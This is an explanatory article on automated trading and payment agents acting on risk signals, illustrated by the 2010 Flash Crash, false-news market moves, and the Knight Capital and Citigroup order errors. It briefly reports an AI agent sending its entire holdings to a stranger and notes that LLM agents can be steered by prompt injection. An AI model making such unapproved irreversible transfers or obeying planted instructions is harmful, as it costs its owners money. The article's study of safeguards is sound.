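# Automated financial agents that act on risk signals without human verification: failures and safeguards

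## How automated systems act on risk signals, and what waiting for a person costs

An automated financial agent is software authorized to trade, lend, liquidate or pay without a person approving each action. Some agents follow fixed rules, and others use an AI model. Many respond to risk signals, which are inputs the software treats as signs of danger or loss, such as a falling price, a news headline, an alert from a monitoring system or a changed risk parameter. Firms use these agents largely because they are fast. An agent can sell a falling asset before a trader has time to react, which may save a lot of money in a real crash.

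Acting quickly does harm when the signal is wrong or the program makes a mistake, because many financial actions cannot be cancelled by the party who made them on its own. ForkLog (2026) reported a small case in which an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holdings, a quarter of a million dollars according to its own post, to a stranger on X who should have received four dollars. A person asked to approve the transfer would very likely have refused. Requiring approval for every sale in a crash, however, could cost more than it saves.

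### From signal to settlement

Suppose a company uses a program to sell shares it owns if their price collapses. The program first receives a signal, such as a data feed's report that the price has fallen 8 per cent in five minutes. The report may be accurate, stale or forged, and the program can rarely tell which from the number alone. It interprets the fall as the start of a collapse rather than ordinary noise, and decides to sell 40,000 shares immediately at whatever price the market offers. It can act on that decision only if it has authority, which in practice means that a broker accepts its credentials and the order is within its limits. Execution happens when the exchange matches the order with a buyer. The shares and the money change hands at settlement, usually on a later date.

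Researchers who study how people work with machines described much of this chain long before AI agents existed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In their model, designers choose how much to automate each stage. For example, a bank can let software watch prices around the clock but leave placing orders to a trader.

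A person can intervene at three points. Human approval comes between decision and execution, so the system does not place an order until someone agrees to it. Human override lets a person stop or reverse the system's actions while it is already acting. Review comes after the event. It can correct the program and occasionally recover money, but it does not prevent the first loss.

In *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI agents that buy, sell and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade autonomy by how much of this work people keep. At level 0 the agent only advises, and people take every action. At level 1 it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At level 2 it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review periodically, so the main human check comes after the money has moved. At level 3 people set only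 goals and constraints.

Fixed-rule programs and LLM agents differ most in how they interpret a signal. A fixed-rule program applies a set condition to the signal. For example, it might sell if the price has fallen more than 8 per cent in five minutes. The same input always produces the same order, and an engineer can read the code to see what it will do. An LLM agent uses a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, to make decisions and call tools such as an order or payment interface. It can respond to a headline that no programmer foresaw, but for the same reason nobody can list its responses in advance. This flexibility also lets an attacker plant instructions in the text it reads, which is known as prompt injection. Mao and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that runs on a language model, holds assets or payment credentials,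 and transacts without approval of each payment. They class fixed-rule bots as "programmatic traders".

In practice, rule-based trading systems often include AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described firms that trade by rules but use established AI techniques, such as decision trees, to improve the forecasts that inform those rules. In April 2025 the Bank did not yet see autonomous AI trading models in widespread use, though it thought their future use plausible.

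### Where the action becomes irreversible

On an exchange, the company can cancel its sell order until the exchange matches it with a buyer, which happens almost immediately if the order is to sell at the market price. After that, neither side can withdraw alone, and only the exchange or a regulator can void the trade.

The grounds for cancelling a trade afterwards are narrow. US exchanges use a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band of permitted prices around a reference price for each share, blocks trades outside the band and can pause trading. In the Federal Register (2022), Nasdaq explained that these bands prevent most erroneous trades, so it would largely stop reviewing "clearly erroneous" trades afterwards if they were made during market hours. A trade inside the band now stands, with a few exceptions. Nasdaq can still review trades in securities that the system does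 not cover (such as rights and warrants), trades that a technical fault let through outside the bands or after a halt, and certain trades for which the reference price was wrong.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, applies a similar rule to off-exchange trades in listed shares. Under its *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an officer who learns of a reviewable trade generally has 30 minutes to void it and, even in extraordinary circumstances, only until trading starts the next day. If a single severe valuation error affects several days of trading, the officer cannot void any trade that has reached its settlement date. During market hours, the seller's reason for selling is not a ground for review, so a company whose program sold at an ordinary market price because of a false headline cannot have the sale voided.

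A bank payment is harder to cancel once a bank has accepted the order. Under section 4-A-211 of New York's commercial code, published by the New York State Senate as *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a sender can cancel an order if the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts. After that, the sender needs the bank's agreement or a payment system rule that allows cancellation. Once the payee's own bank has accepted, the order must also have been unauthorized, or the sender must have mistakenly ordered a duplicate payment, a payment to someone with no right to the money, or too large a payment. If a program repays a genuine debt early because of a false alert, none of these grounds seems to apply, because it has paid the right creditor the right amount.

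On Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large transfers, there is little time to stop a payment. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J* (2022), payment occurs when the Reserve Bank credits the receiving bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first, and the credit is "final and irrevocable when made". This ordinarily happens a short time after the order arrives. After that, the remaining recourse is a legal claim under the law of mistake and restitution, which may take far longer than the payment did.

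The Ethereum blockchain relies on validators instead of a bank to confirm transactions. Validators are computers whose owners have staked currency that they can lose if the computer breaks the rules. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, a signed transaction first enters a pool of pending transactions. In each 12-second slot, one validator proposes a block of transactions, and other validators rerun them and vote on the block. The block is final once votes representing two-thirds of the staked currency have linked the right checkpoints. To revert it after that, an attacker would have to lose at least a third of all the currency staked on the network. Another page, *single slot finality*, puts the wait for finality at about fifteen minutes.

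Those fifteen minutes protect the recipient against a rewriting of the chain, but they give the sender no right to withdraw. The network checks that the sender has the funds and used the correct key, and a mistaken agent's transfer will normally pass both checks. Once a block includes the transfer, the sender in practice cannot get the money back unless the recipient returns it or the transfer passes through a smart contract with a built-in delay or way to cancel. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its code.

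### Two errors and a rule for choosing between them

An agent can fail by acting on a false alarm. It may sell sound assets, withdraw credit from a solvent borrower, or liquidate a loan by selling the borrower's collateral because its value appears to have fallen too close to the debt. In March 2026, an automated price update at the crypto lender Aave triggered the liquidation of healthy loans. An agent can also act too late on a true signal, while the price keeps falling or a thief keeps withdrawing money. Requiring human approval reduces losses from false alarms but increases losses from delay.

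A simple rule compares them. Let p be the chance that an alert is true, W the loss from acting on a false alarm, and D the extra loss from waiting for a check when the danger is real. Let c be the share of false alarms that the check catches. An agent that acts at once loses W whenever the alert is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. An agent that waits loses D when the alert is true, and still loses W on the false alarms that the reviewer lets through, so its expected loss is p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × W. Subtracting what the two have in common leaves the condition under which acting at once is better:

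p × D > (1 − p) × c × W

In an example with invented figures, a monitoring system takes 100,000 readings, 100 of which reflect a real danger. It detects 99 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless readings. That yields 99 true alerts and 999 false ones, so p, the probability that an alert is real, is 99 out of 1,098, or about 9 per cent. Most alerts are false despite the detector's 99 per cent accuracy because harmless readings are so much more common than dangerous ones.

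If a mistaken sale costs $500,000 and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of false alarms, the expected losses per alert are as follows.

| Extra loss from waiting (D) | Expected loss if the agent acts at once | Expected loss if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $455,000 | $226,000 | Wait |
| About $4.5 million | $455,000 | $455,000 | Equal |
| $10 million | $455,000 | $947,000 | Act at once |

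In every row, more than nine in ten alerts are false, but acting at once is still correct in the last row because delay there is expensive enough to justify acting on an alert that is probably false.

In a real emergency, D grows with time. If losses run at $100,000 a minute, a reviewer in this example has about 45 minutes before waiting becomes the worse choice, but at $5 million a minute, the reviewer has less than a minute. The value of c is equally open to doubt. If a reviewer approves everything, no false alarms are caught, so c is zero and the firm bears the cost of the delay for no benefit. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never rejects a true alert. If reviewers sometimes do, D should include the resulting losses.

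### What the rule leaves out

The calculation leaves out the effect of other agents. When many agents hold similar assets and respond to the same price, each sale pushes the price down and triggers the next. W may look small to each firm even when the loss to the market as a whole is large. A firm that expects others to sell first also faces a higher D, which perversely gives it more reason to skip the check. The Bank of England warned that AI-based traders could take increasingly correlated positions, perhaps because they rely on the same few models or data sets, and that this could worsen forced selling under stress. It also noted that individual institutions may not account for the collective effect of their actions.

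The estimate of p in the example, 9 per cent, applies when false alerts are accidental, but someone who profits from a panic sale can forge alerts. If attackers add 1,000 forged alerts to the 1,098, p falls below 5 per cent and the break-even value of D doubles to about $9.1 million, which favours waiting. But a skilled forger also designs the alerts to deceive the reviewer. If that halves c, the break-even value drops back to about $4.5 million, because a less effective check justifies less delay. A firm that estimates p and c from years without attacks may therefore be badly wrong about both.

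Instead of choosing only between acting and waiting, an agent can often take a reversible step first, such as freezing an account or holding a payment, and leave the irreversible one to a person. Suppose that in the example a freeze costs $20,000 per alert and stops all further loss while someone checks. The expected loss, which consists of the cost of the freeze and of the false alarms that the reviewer misses, is then about $65,000. This is lower than the expected loss from either acting or waiting at every value of D in the table. Similarly, the Federal Reserve's rule for its FedNow instant payment service gives banks extra time when they suspect fraud, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud*.

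Freezing works best when the danger is that money will leave the account. It does little for an investor whose shares are losing value, since it doesn't stop the price from falling, and it can hurt a borrower who needs to add collateral before a deadline.

### Kinds of safeguard

Approval and override both require a person who is awake and paying attention. Other safeguards work without one and change different parts of the calculation.

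A hard limit is a cap on size, price or loss that is enforced outside the program or model making the decisions, which cannot change it. It puts an upper bound on W. A rate limit caps how much a system may do or change within a given time. This spreads a mistake over several steps, so someone may notice it after the first, but it also slows justified sales.

A time delay is a fixed wait before an instruction is executed, during which people or other programs can inspect or cancel the instruction. Unlike an approval step, it lets the instruction proceed if nobody objects. A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when a price or flow crosses a threshold, as with the trading pauses in Limit Up-Limit Down. A kill switch stops an agent from acting and, in some designs, cancels its open orders, but it cannot cancel an order that the exchange has already matched.

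Corroboration means confirming a signal from a second, independent source before acting on it, and it can greatly increase p. If the agent in the illustrative example acted only when a second, independent and equally accurate detector also gave the alarm, about 98 of the 99 true alerts would remain, but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. The chance that an alert is true would rise from 9 to about 91 per cent, and the break-even value of D would fall from $4.5 million to about $46,000, so acting at once would be the better choice in far more cases. All of this gain depends on the detectors being independent. Two detectors that read the same price feed will repeat the same error, so the second alert adds almost no information.

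## The market falls of May 2010 and April 2013

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No news explained the fall or the recovery. On 23 April 2013, prices fell by about 1 per cent in roughly three minutes after hackers published a false news report. Investigators could use the records of individual trading accounts to trace the role of automated selling in 2010. Regulators published no such reconstruction for 2013, and much of the commentary on the role of news-reading programs is inference.

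### A program that raised the volume it was reading

The main account of the 2010 fall is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By its account, the day opened with worries about European debt, and the euro fell sharply from about 1 p.m. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling and buyers scarce, a mutual fund group later identified as Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Selling it offsets losses on shares the seller still holds.

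People at the fund decided to hedge, and a program then set the pace of the sale. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It therefore used volume to gauge how much selling the market could absorb. This is often reasonable, because an order of a given size usually moves prices less in a busy market.

On 6 May much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold a large position. They bought some of the fund's contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In the last 14 seconds before trading paused, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each resale counted as volume even though no long-term investor had taken the contract off the market. The selling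 program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

A small model with invented figures illustrates how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other traders would exchange 10,000 contracts a minute without the program, and fast traders resell each of the program's contracts k times. If total volume in one minute is V, the program sells 0.09 × V in the next, and total volume becomes 10,000 + (1 + k) × 0.09 × V. Volume eventually settles at 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k)).

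| Resales of each contract (k) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 contracts at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 4 | 18,182 | 1,636 | 46 minutes |
| 8 | 52,632 | 4,737 | 16 minutes |

In all of these rows, no new investor wants to sell and no news arrives. If fast traders resell each contract more than about ten times, trading volume never levels off, and the program sells faster and faster until it has sold everything.

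The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes and all 75,000 in about 20. According to the staff report, the same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using manual trading and programs based on price and time as well as volume. The 2010 sale was at least fifteen times as fast. The 9 per cent setting capped the program's share of trading volume, so the number of contracts it sold could rise as volume rose. A fixed maximum per minute, or a price below which the program had to stop, would have broken the loop.

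### How much of the fall the order explains

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the emphasis on this one order. It said that the order's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, that the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of the order was sold while prices were rising. The company had an interest in defending its market, but its figures are mostly compatible with the regulators' account. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the low point, it must have sold the other 40,000, or 53 per cent, during the recovery.

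The 5 per cent figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because a program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume is selling less than 9 per cent of the current minute's volume whenever trading speeds up. If volume doubles every minute, the program's share is 4.5 per cent, even though it sells more contracts each minute.

Shares of total volume also don't distinguish contracts that traders passed along from those they kept. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used account-level records in *The Flash Crash* to separate the two. They found that the combined net holdings of the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell, so others had to take the rest. Between 2:32 p.m. and the pause, the accounts that the researchers classed as fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than the fundamental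 buyers bought. That gap is close to the 35,000 contracts that the fund sold in the same period. If everyone else had traded the same way without the fund, longer-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced. But other traders were reacting to the falling price, so the comparison suggests how much the fund's order mattered but doesn't prove what would have happened without it.

The same records suggest that high-frequency traders did not panic. The relationship between their holdings and price changes stayed much the same during the fall as on the previous three days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. But fast traders did little to stabilize prices in normal conditions either. On those earlier days, they made about 34 per cent of all aggressive sales (sales that filled existing buy orders), but 55 per cent of those in the last 100 contracts before the best available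 price dropped. Kirilenko and colleagues take this to mean that fast traders often traded against slower participants' out-of-date orders. Fast traders had no obligation to keep buying, so the market could run short of buyers even if they behaved as usual.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders, and said this had contributed to the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether large imbalances in orders far from the current price, such as those attributed to Sarao, predicted later price movements. They found little or no relationship, and concluded that the fund's order, its method of selling and the unsettled market were enough to explain the fall. They could not rule out that some program withdrew in response to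 those distant orders, because the code of the programs active that day is not public.

*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers a partial explanation for the order's unusual effect. Arbitrage firms normally buy futures when they become cheap relative to the shares and sell the shares at the same time, which spreads selling pressure across markets. The paper presents suggestive evidence that this activity broke down. The fund then had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone, which also made the sale very expensive for the fund. An INSEAD Knowledge account of the research adds that the first shares to lose their price alignment across trading venues were also the first to crash.

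Kyle and Obizhaeva group the 2010 crash with four earlier ones that also coincided with very large sales. One of those sales was the unwinding of the rogue trader Jérôme Kerviel's positions. They chose crashes for which they had data on the size of the sale, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how often large orders cause no trouble. In a statement on the Sarao case, CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash, and said that regulators agreed. That is hard to reconcile with a staff report whose account of the collapse begins with a sale of futures. The best-supported explanation is that a large order was sold too fast into a market with few buyers, and that several other weaknesses then made the fall worse.

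### Five seconds without trading

By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The price had dropped nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds.

The safeguard monitors stop orders, which become active once the price reaches a set level. One triggered stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's system detects that such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6 per cent at the time, it stops matching orders, though traders can still place, change or cancel them. An auction then sets a new starting price before normal trading resumes.

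Prices stabilized when trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m. By 2:55, according to Aldrich and colleagues, the E-mini was back at its level before the steep fall, although the fund's program was still selling for part of that time. CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to enter orders. The timing supports that view, but the public feed also changed how it labeled some trades at almost the same moment. Aldrich and colleagues found that the feed had been reporting some trades in a large S&P 500 fund with growing delays, so traders may have mistaken old prices for new ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and leave open whether the pause, the corrected labels or both brought buyers back.

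The futures pause did not protect individual shares. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, all after the E-mini had begun to recover. One-cent trades were possible because some market makers met their duty to quote with placeholder bids at absurdly low prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled those trades, but did not cancel sales made at a loss of 40 per cent.

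Part of the shortage of buyers came from firms' own safeguards. The staff report says that many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved past preset thresholds, so that traders and risk managers could assess conditions. Pausing for human review was sensible for each firm, but when many firms did it at once, they withdrew the buy orders that other people's automatic sales depended on.

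### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army used the hijacked Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, cite an estimate that the companies in the S&P 500 lost $136 billion, or about 1 per cent of their value, within three minutes. AP staff and the White House quickly denied the report, and by about 1:13 p.m. the index had regained nearly all of the loss.

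An investor who sold $10 million of shares at the bottom and bought them back after the recovery would have lost about $100,000 and had no grounds to void the sale. An investor who instead spent six minutes checking other news agencies would have lost almost nothing, but could not have known that at 1:08 p.m. If the report had been true, the delay might have cost far more than 1 per cent.

Many commentators blamed programs that read news and trade on it. Such programs existed at the time. News companies were already selling feeds designed for computers, and some trading firms were monitoring social media. The fall also began very soon after the post. A program set to treat AP as a reliable source would have accepted the post, since it really did come from AP's account.

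The speed of the 2013 fall is good evidence that automated trading contributed, but it does not establish how much of the selling came from software that interpreted the text of the tweet. A person with a trading screen can sell within a minute of reading a headline. Other programs react only to prices, so a few early sales could have set off stop orders or led market makers to withdraw, without any of that software processing the tweet. Each of these kinds of selling can produce the same price chart. Separating them would require records that match each early order to an account and to the data its program used, and investigators have not published such records for 2013.

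### A false report that raised prices

On 7 April 2025 a false headline moved the market much further, and upwards. Share prices had been dropping because of new US tariffs when posts on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Jones (2025) in Euronews traced the claim to a Fox News interview that morning with Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser. Hassett was asked about such a pause and said only that the president would decide. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) attributed the headline to one person's misreading of his answer.

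The claim soon appeared to have several sources. According to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion dollar* (2025), an anonymous X account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated it about a minute after an earlier post. CNBC discussed it on air, and Reuters then published a headline citing CNBC. A program that required two established news organizations to agree would have found them, although both relied on the same unverified posts. PolitiFact reports that CNBC's journalists repeatedly told viewers that the White House had not confirmed the story, but the on-screen graphic showed the claim. CNBC corrected it within about 20 minutes, and Reuters withdrew its story.

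Published figures for the rise differ because they are measured from different starting prices. The Journal gives nearly 6 per cent, measured from just before the headline appeared on CNBC and Reuters. Fortune (2025) reported more than 7 per cent. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that the index went from 4.7 per cent below the previous close to 3.4 per cent above it. That is a rise of 8.5 per cent, but it includes a recovery that had begun before the rumour spread.

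Dow Jones Market Data put the gain between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. at $2.4 trillion, which fits a rise of nearly 6 per cent, since the companies in the index were worth a little over $40 trillion at the time. The index then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, after the White House denial, and finished the day down 0.2 per cent. California Insider's *US Market Briefly Rallies Following Reports by CNBC, Reuters of a Tariff* repeats a financial newsletter's larger figure of a $6 trillion swing in half an hour. The gain and loss together come to only $4.9 trillion, so the newsletter must have used a different starting point or method.

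The timing leaves some doubt about how much of the $2.4 trillion the false report caused. Wealth Professional places the Walter Bloomberg post at 10:13 a.m., five minutes after the measured rise began. Some traders may have heard the rumour earlier, or prices may already have been recovering for other reasons. The role of trading programs is as uncertain as in 2013. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheered when they heard the news, so people believed it too.

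The rising price was the danger for a fund that had sold futures to protect itself. If a program had bought those futures back at the top, the fund would have taken a loss and lost its protection just before prices dropped again. Ignoring all such headlines would also have been costly, because on 9 April Trump announced a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs, again excluding China, and the S&P 500 rose by more than 9 per cent that day.

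### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced temporary pauses for individual shares that moved too far in five minutes. From April 2013 they replaced these with the Limit Up-Limit Down price bands. The reference price at the centre of each band is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For most large-company shares priced above $3, the band extends 5 per cent either way. It is wider for many smaller companies and cheaper shares, and for some securities it doubles near the end of the day.

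Suppose shares in a large company have a reference price of $50 and may not trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. A program reads a false headline and tries to sell 40,000 shares at any price. Buyers take 25,000 as the price falls to $47.50, and then no more appear. The remaining 15,000 shares stay on offer at $47.50 because the exchange cannot execute a sale at a lower price.

When the lowest offer in the market reaches the bottom of the band, a 15-second period begins. If buyers take all the shares offered at $47.50 or the seller cancels the order in that time, trading continues normally. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause in its trading on all US exchanges. During the pause, the seller can discover that the headline was false and cancel the order for the last 15,000 shares. An auction then sets a new price, but the sale of the first 25,000 shares stands.

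The band also moves, because the reference price changes when the five-minute average has shifted by at least 1 per cent, but at most once every 30 seconds. If the average falls to $49.40, the lower limit becomes $46.93. A share can therefore lose much more than 5 per cent over an hour without a pause if it falls gradually.

In April 2013 the index fell by far less than 5 per cent. A separate rule halts the whole US stock market, but only when the S&P 500 has fallen at least 7 per cent from the previous day's close, so it could not have interrupted the surge of April 2025. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading in none of 300 runs of simulated markets hit by a false headline.

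### Whether pauses calm markets

A pause in trading gives people time to check a signal and lets new buyers arrive, but it may also change behaviour before it begins. Someone who needs to sell today and sees the price approaching the threshold that triggers a pause has a reason to sell at once. If enough people do so, their selling pushes the price to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam set it out formally in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

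Evidence for the effect is strongest where reaching a limit can shut traders out for a long time. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which could not move beyond a daily limit, tended to accelerate as they approached the upper limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weaker. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move in a main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move. The market closed early on 4 and 7 January. On 7 January, the index reached the 7 per cent threshold within minutes of reopening after the first halt, and regulators suspended the rule that day. Prices might have fallen sharply anyway, but the second threshold was so close to the first that anyone still holding shares had a strong reason to sell quickly.

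US pauses last only five minutes, which should weaken the incentive to rush. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, examined Nasdaq order data on the pauses introduced after the 2010 crash. They found that a pause tended to interrupt a price trend and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

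Pausing many securities at once can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade like a company's. Arbitrage firms keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading both. When trading in either was paused, they could not do this safely, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The 2010 crash had the opposite problem, because a pause in one market left others open.

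The evidence supports short trading pauses as a way to interrupt a self-reinforcing fall and give people time to check its cause, but it does not show that pauses reliably reduce volatility. A faulty program can also resume when trading reopens, so stopping it depends on controls at the firm that runs it or at its broker.

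## Order errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares and created a $444 billion order. An automated order has to pass through the same kinds of limits, warnings and stops whatever prompted it, so both cases are relevant even though neither error began with a risk signal. Regulators have published unusually detailed accounts of how these controls performed in both cases.

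### Old code on one server

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received a customer's order, called the parent order, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

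Power Peg had used a counter to add up completed trades and stop sending child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if activated.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on the Power Peg function. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new function. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

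When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

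These trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would probably have stopped very few of them. The error was the repetition of orders, and to catch it Knight needed to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, or to cap the running total. Knight did have a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the best available quote, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they were for the opening auction and were received before the market opened.

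### The 45 minutes at Knight

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of regular trading at 9:30, a separate group of orders for early trading caused one of Knight's systems to send staff 97 automated emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who read them and knew that Power Peg had been out of use for nine years would have had good reason to investigate, and almost an hour and a half to do so before regular trading began.

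At the open, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to order entry. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly trace them.

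Knight's unwanted purchases and sales together reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in about a second. At that pace, even a $100 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds if Knight had connected it to order entry. If the loss had shrunk in proportion to the position, it would have been about $7 million. One Knight trading group already had a similar control, software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their loss limits.

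Staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change, a common response to a software failure, allowed incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC criticized Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so disconnecting first and finding the cause afterwards would have been far cheaper.

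Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate price quotes in live trading. It changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The Citigroup error began with a client who wanted to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk of buying them, a trader prepared to sell a basket of European shares. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

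One field on the screen normally showed the basket's total value, which would have exposed the mistake. That morning its price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which contained the digits the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader checked only this one.

Citigroup's systems stopped most of the basket in stages.

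| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | Not stated | $58 million |
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after execution began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

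The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day according to how much of each stock usually trades at a given time. As a result, Citigroup sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. The algorithm was designed to get a good average price, but it also limited how fast the shares were sold. An instruction to sell everything at once could have caused a much larger loss.

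Controls in the execution system then suspended 242 of the 284 orders. Limits on the rate of messages appear to have caused most of the suspensions. A separate control, which suspended a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived, stopped only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The higher threshold may have prevented needless suspensions in 2020, but two years later it allowed Citigroup to sell more shares by mistake.

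Citigroup sold about 24 times what the trader had intended and lost $48 million. A leading index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA said the fall coincided with the sales but did not estimate how much of it they caused. It was a public holiday in the UK, so fewer buyers than usual may have been present.

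### Alerts that reached the wrong desk

Within six seconds of the first order arriving, the execution system issued 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave and had handed over its duties at 8:48, eight minutes before the orders arrived. The desk covering for it mainly handled orders from outside clients.

Clients were soon asking that desk why the market was falling. Its staff called other trading desks and searched newswires, while the alerts were in their own monitoring system. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the system's display linked the alerts to a single desk and trader. The covering desk still did not report them to anyone.

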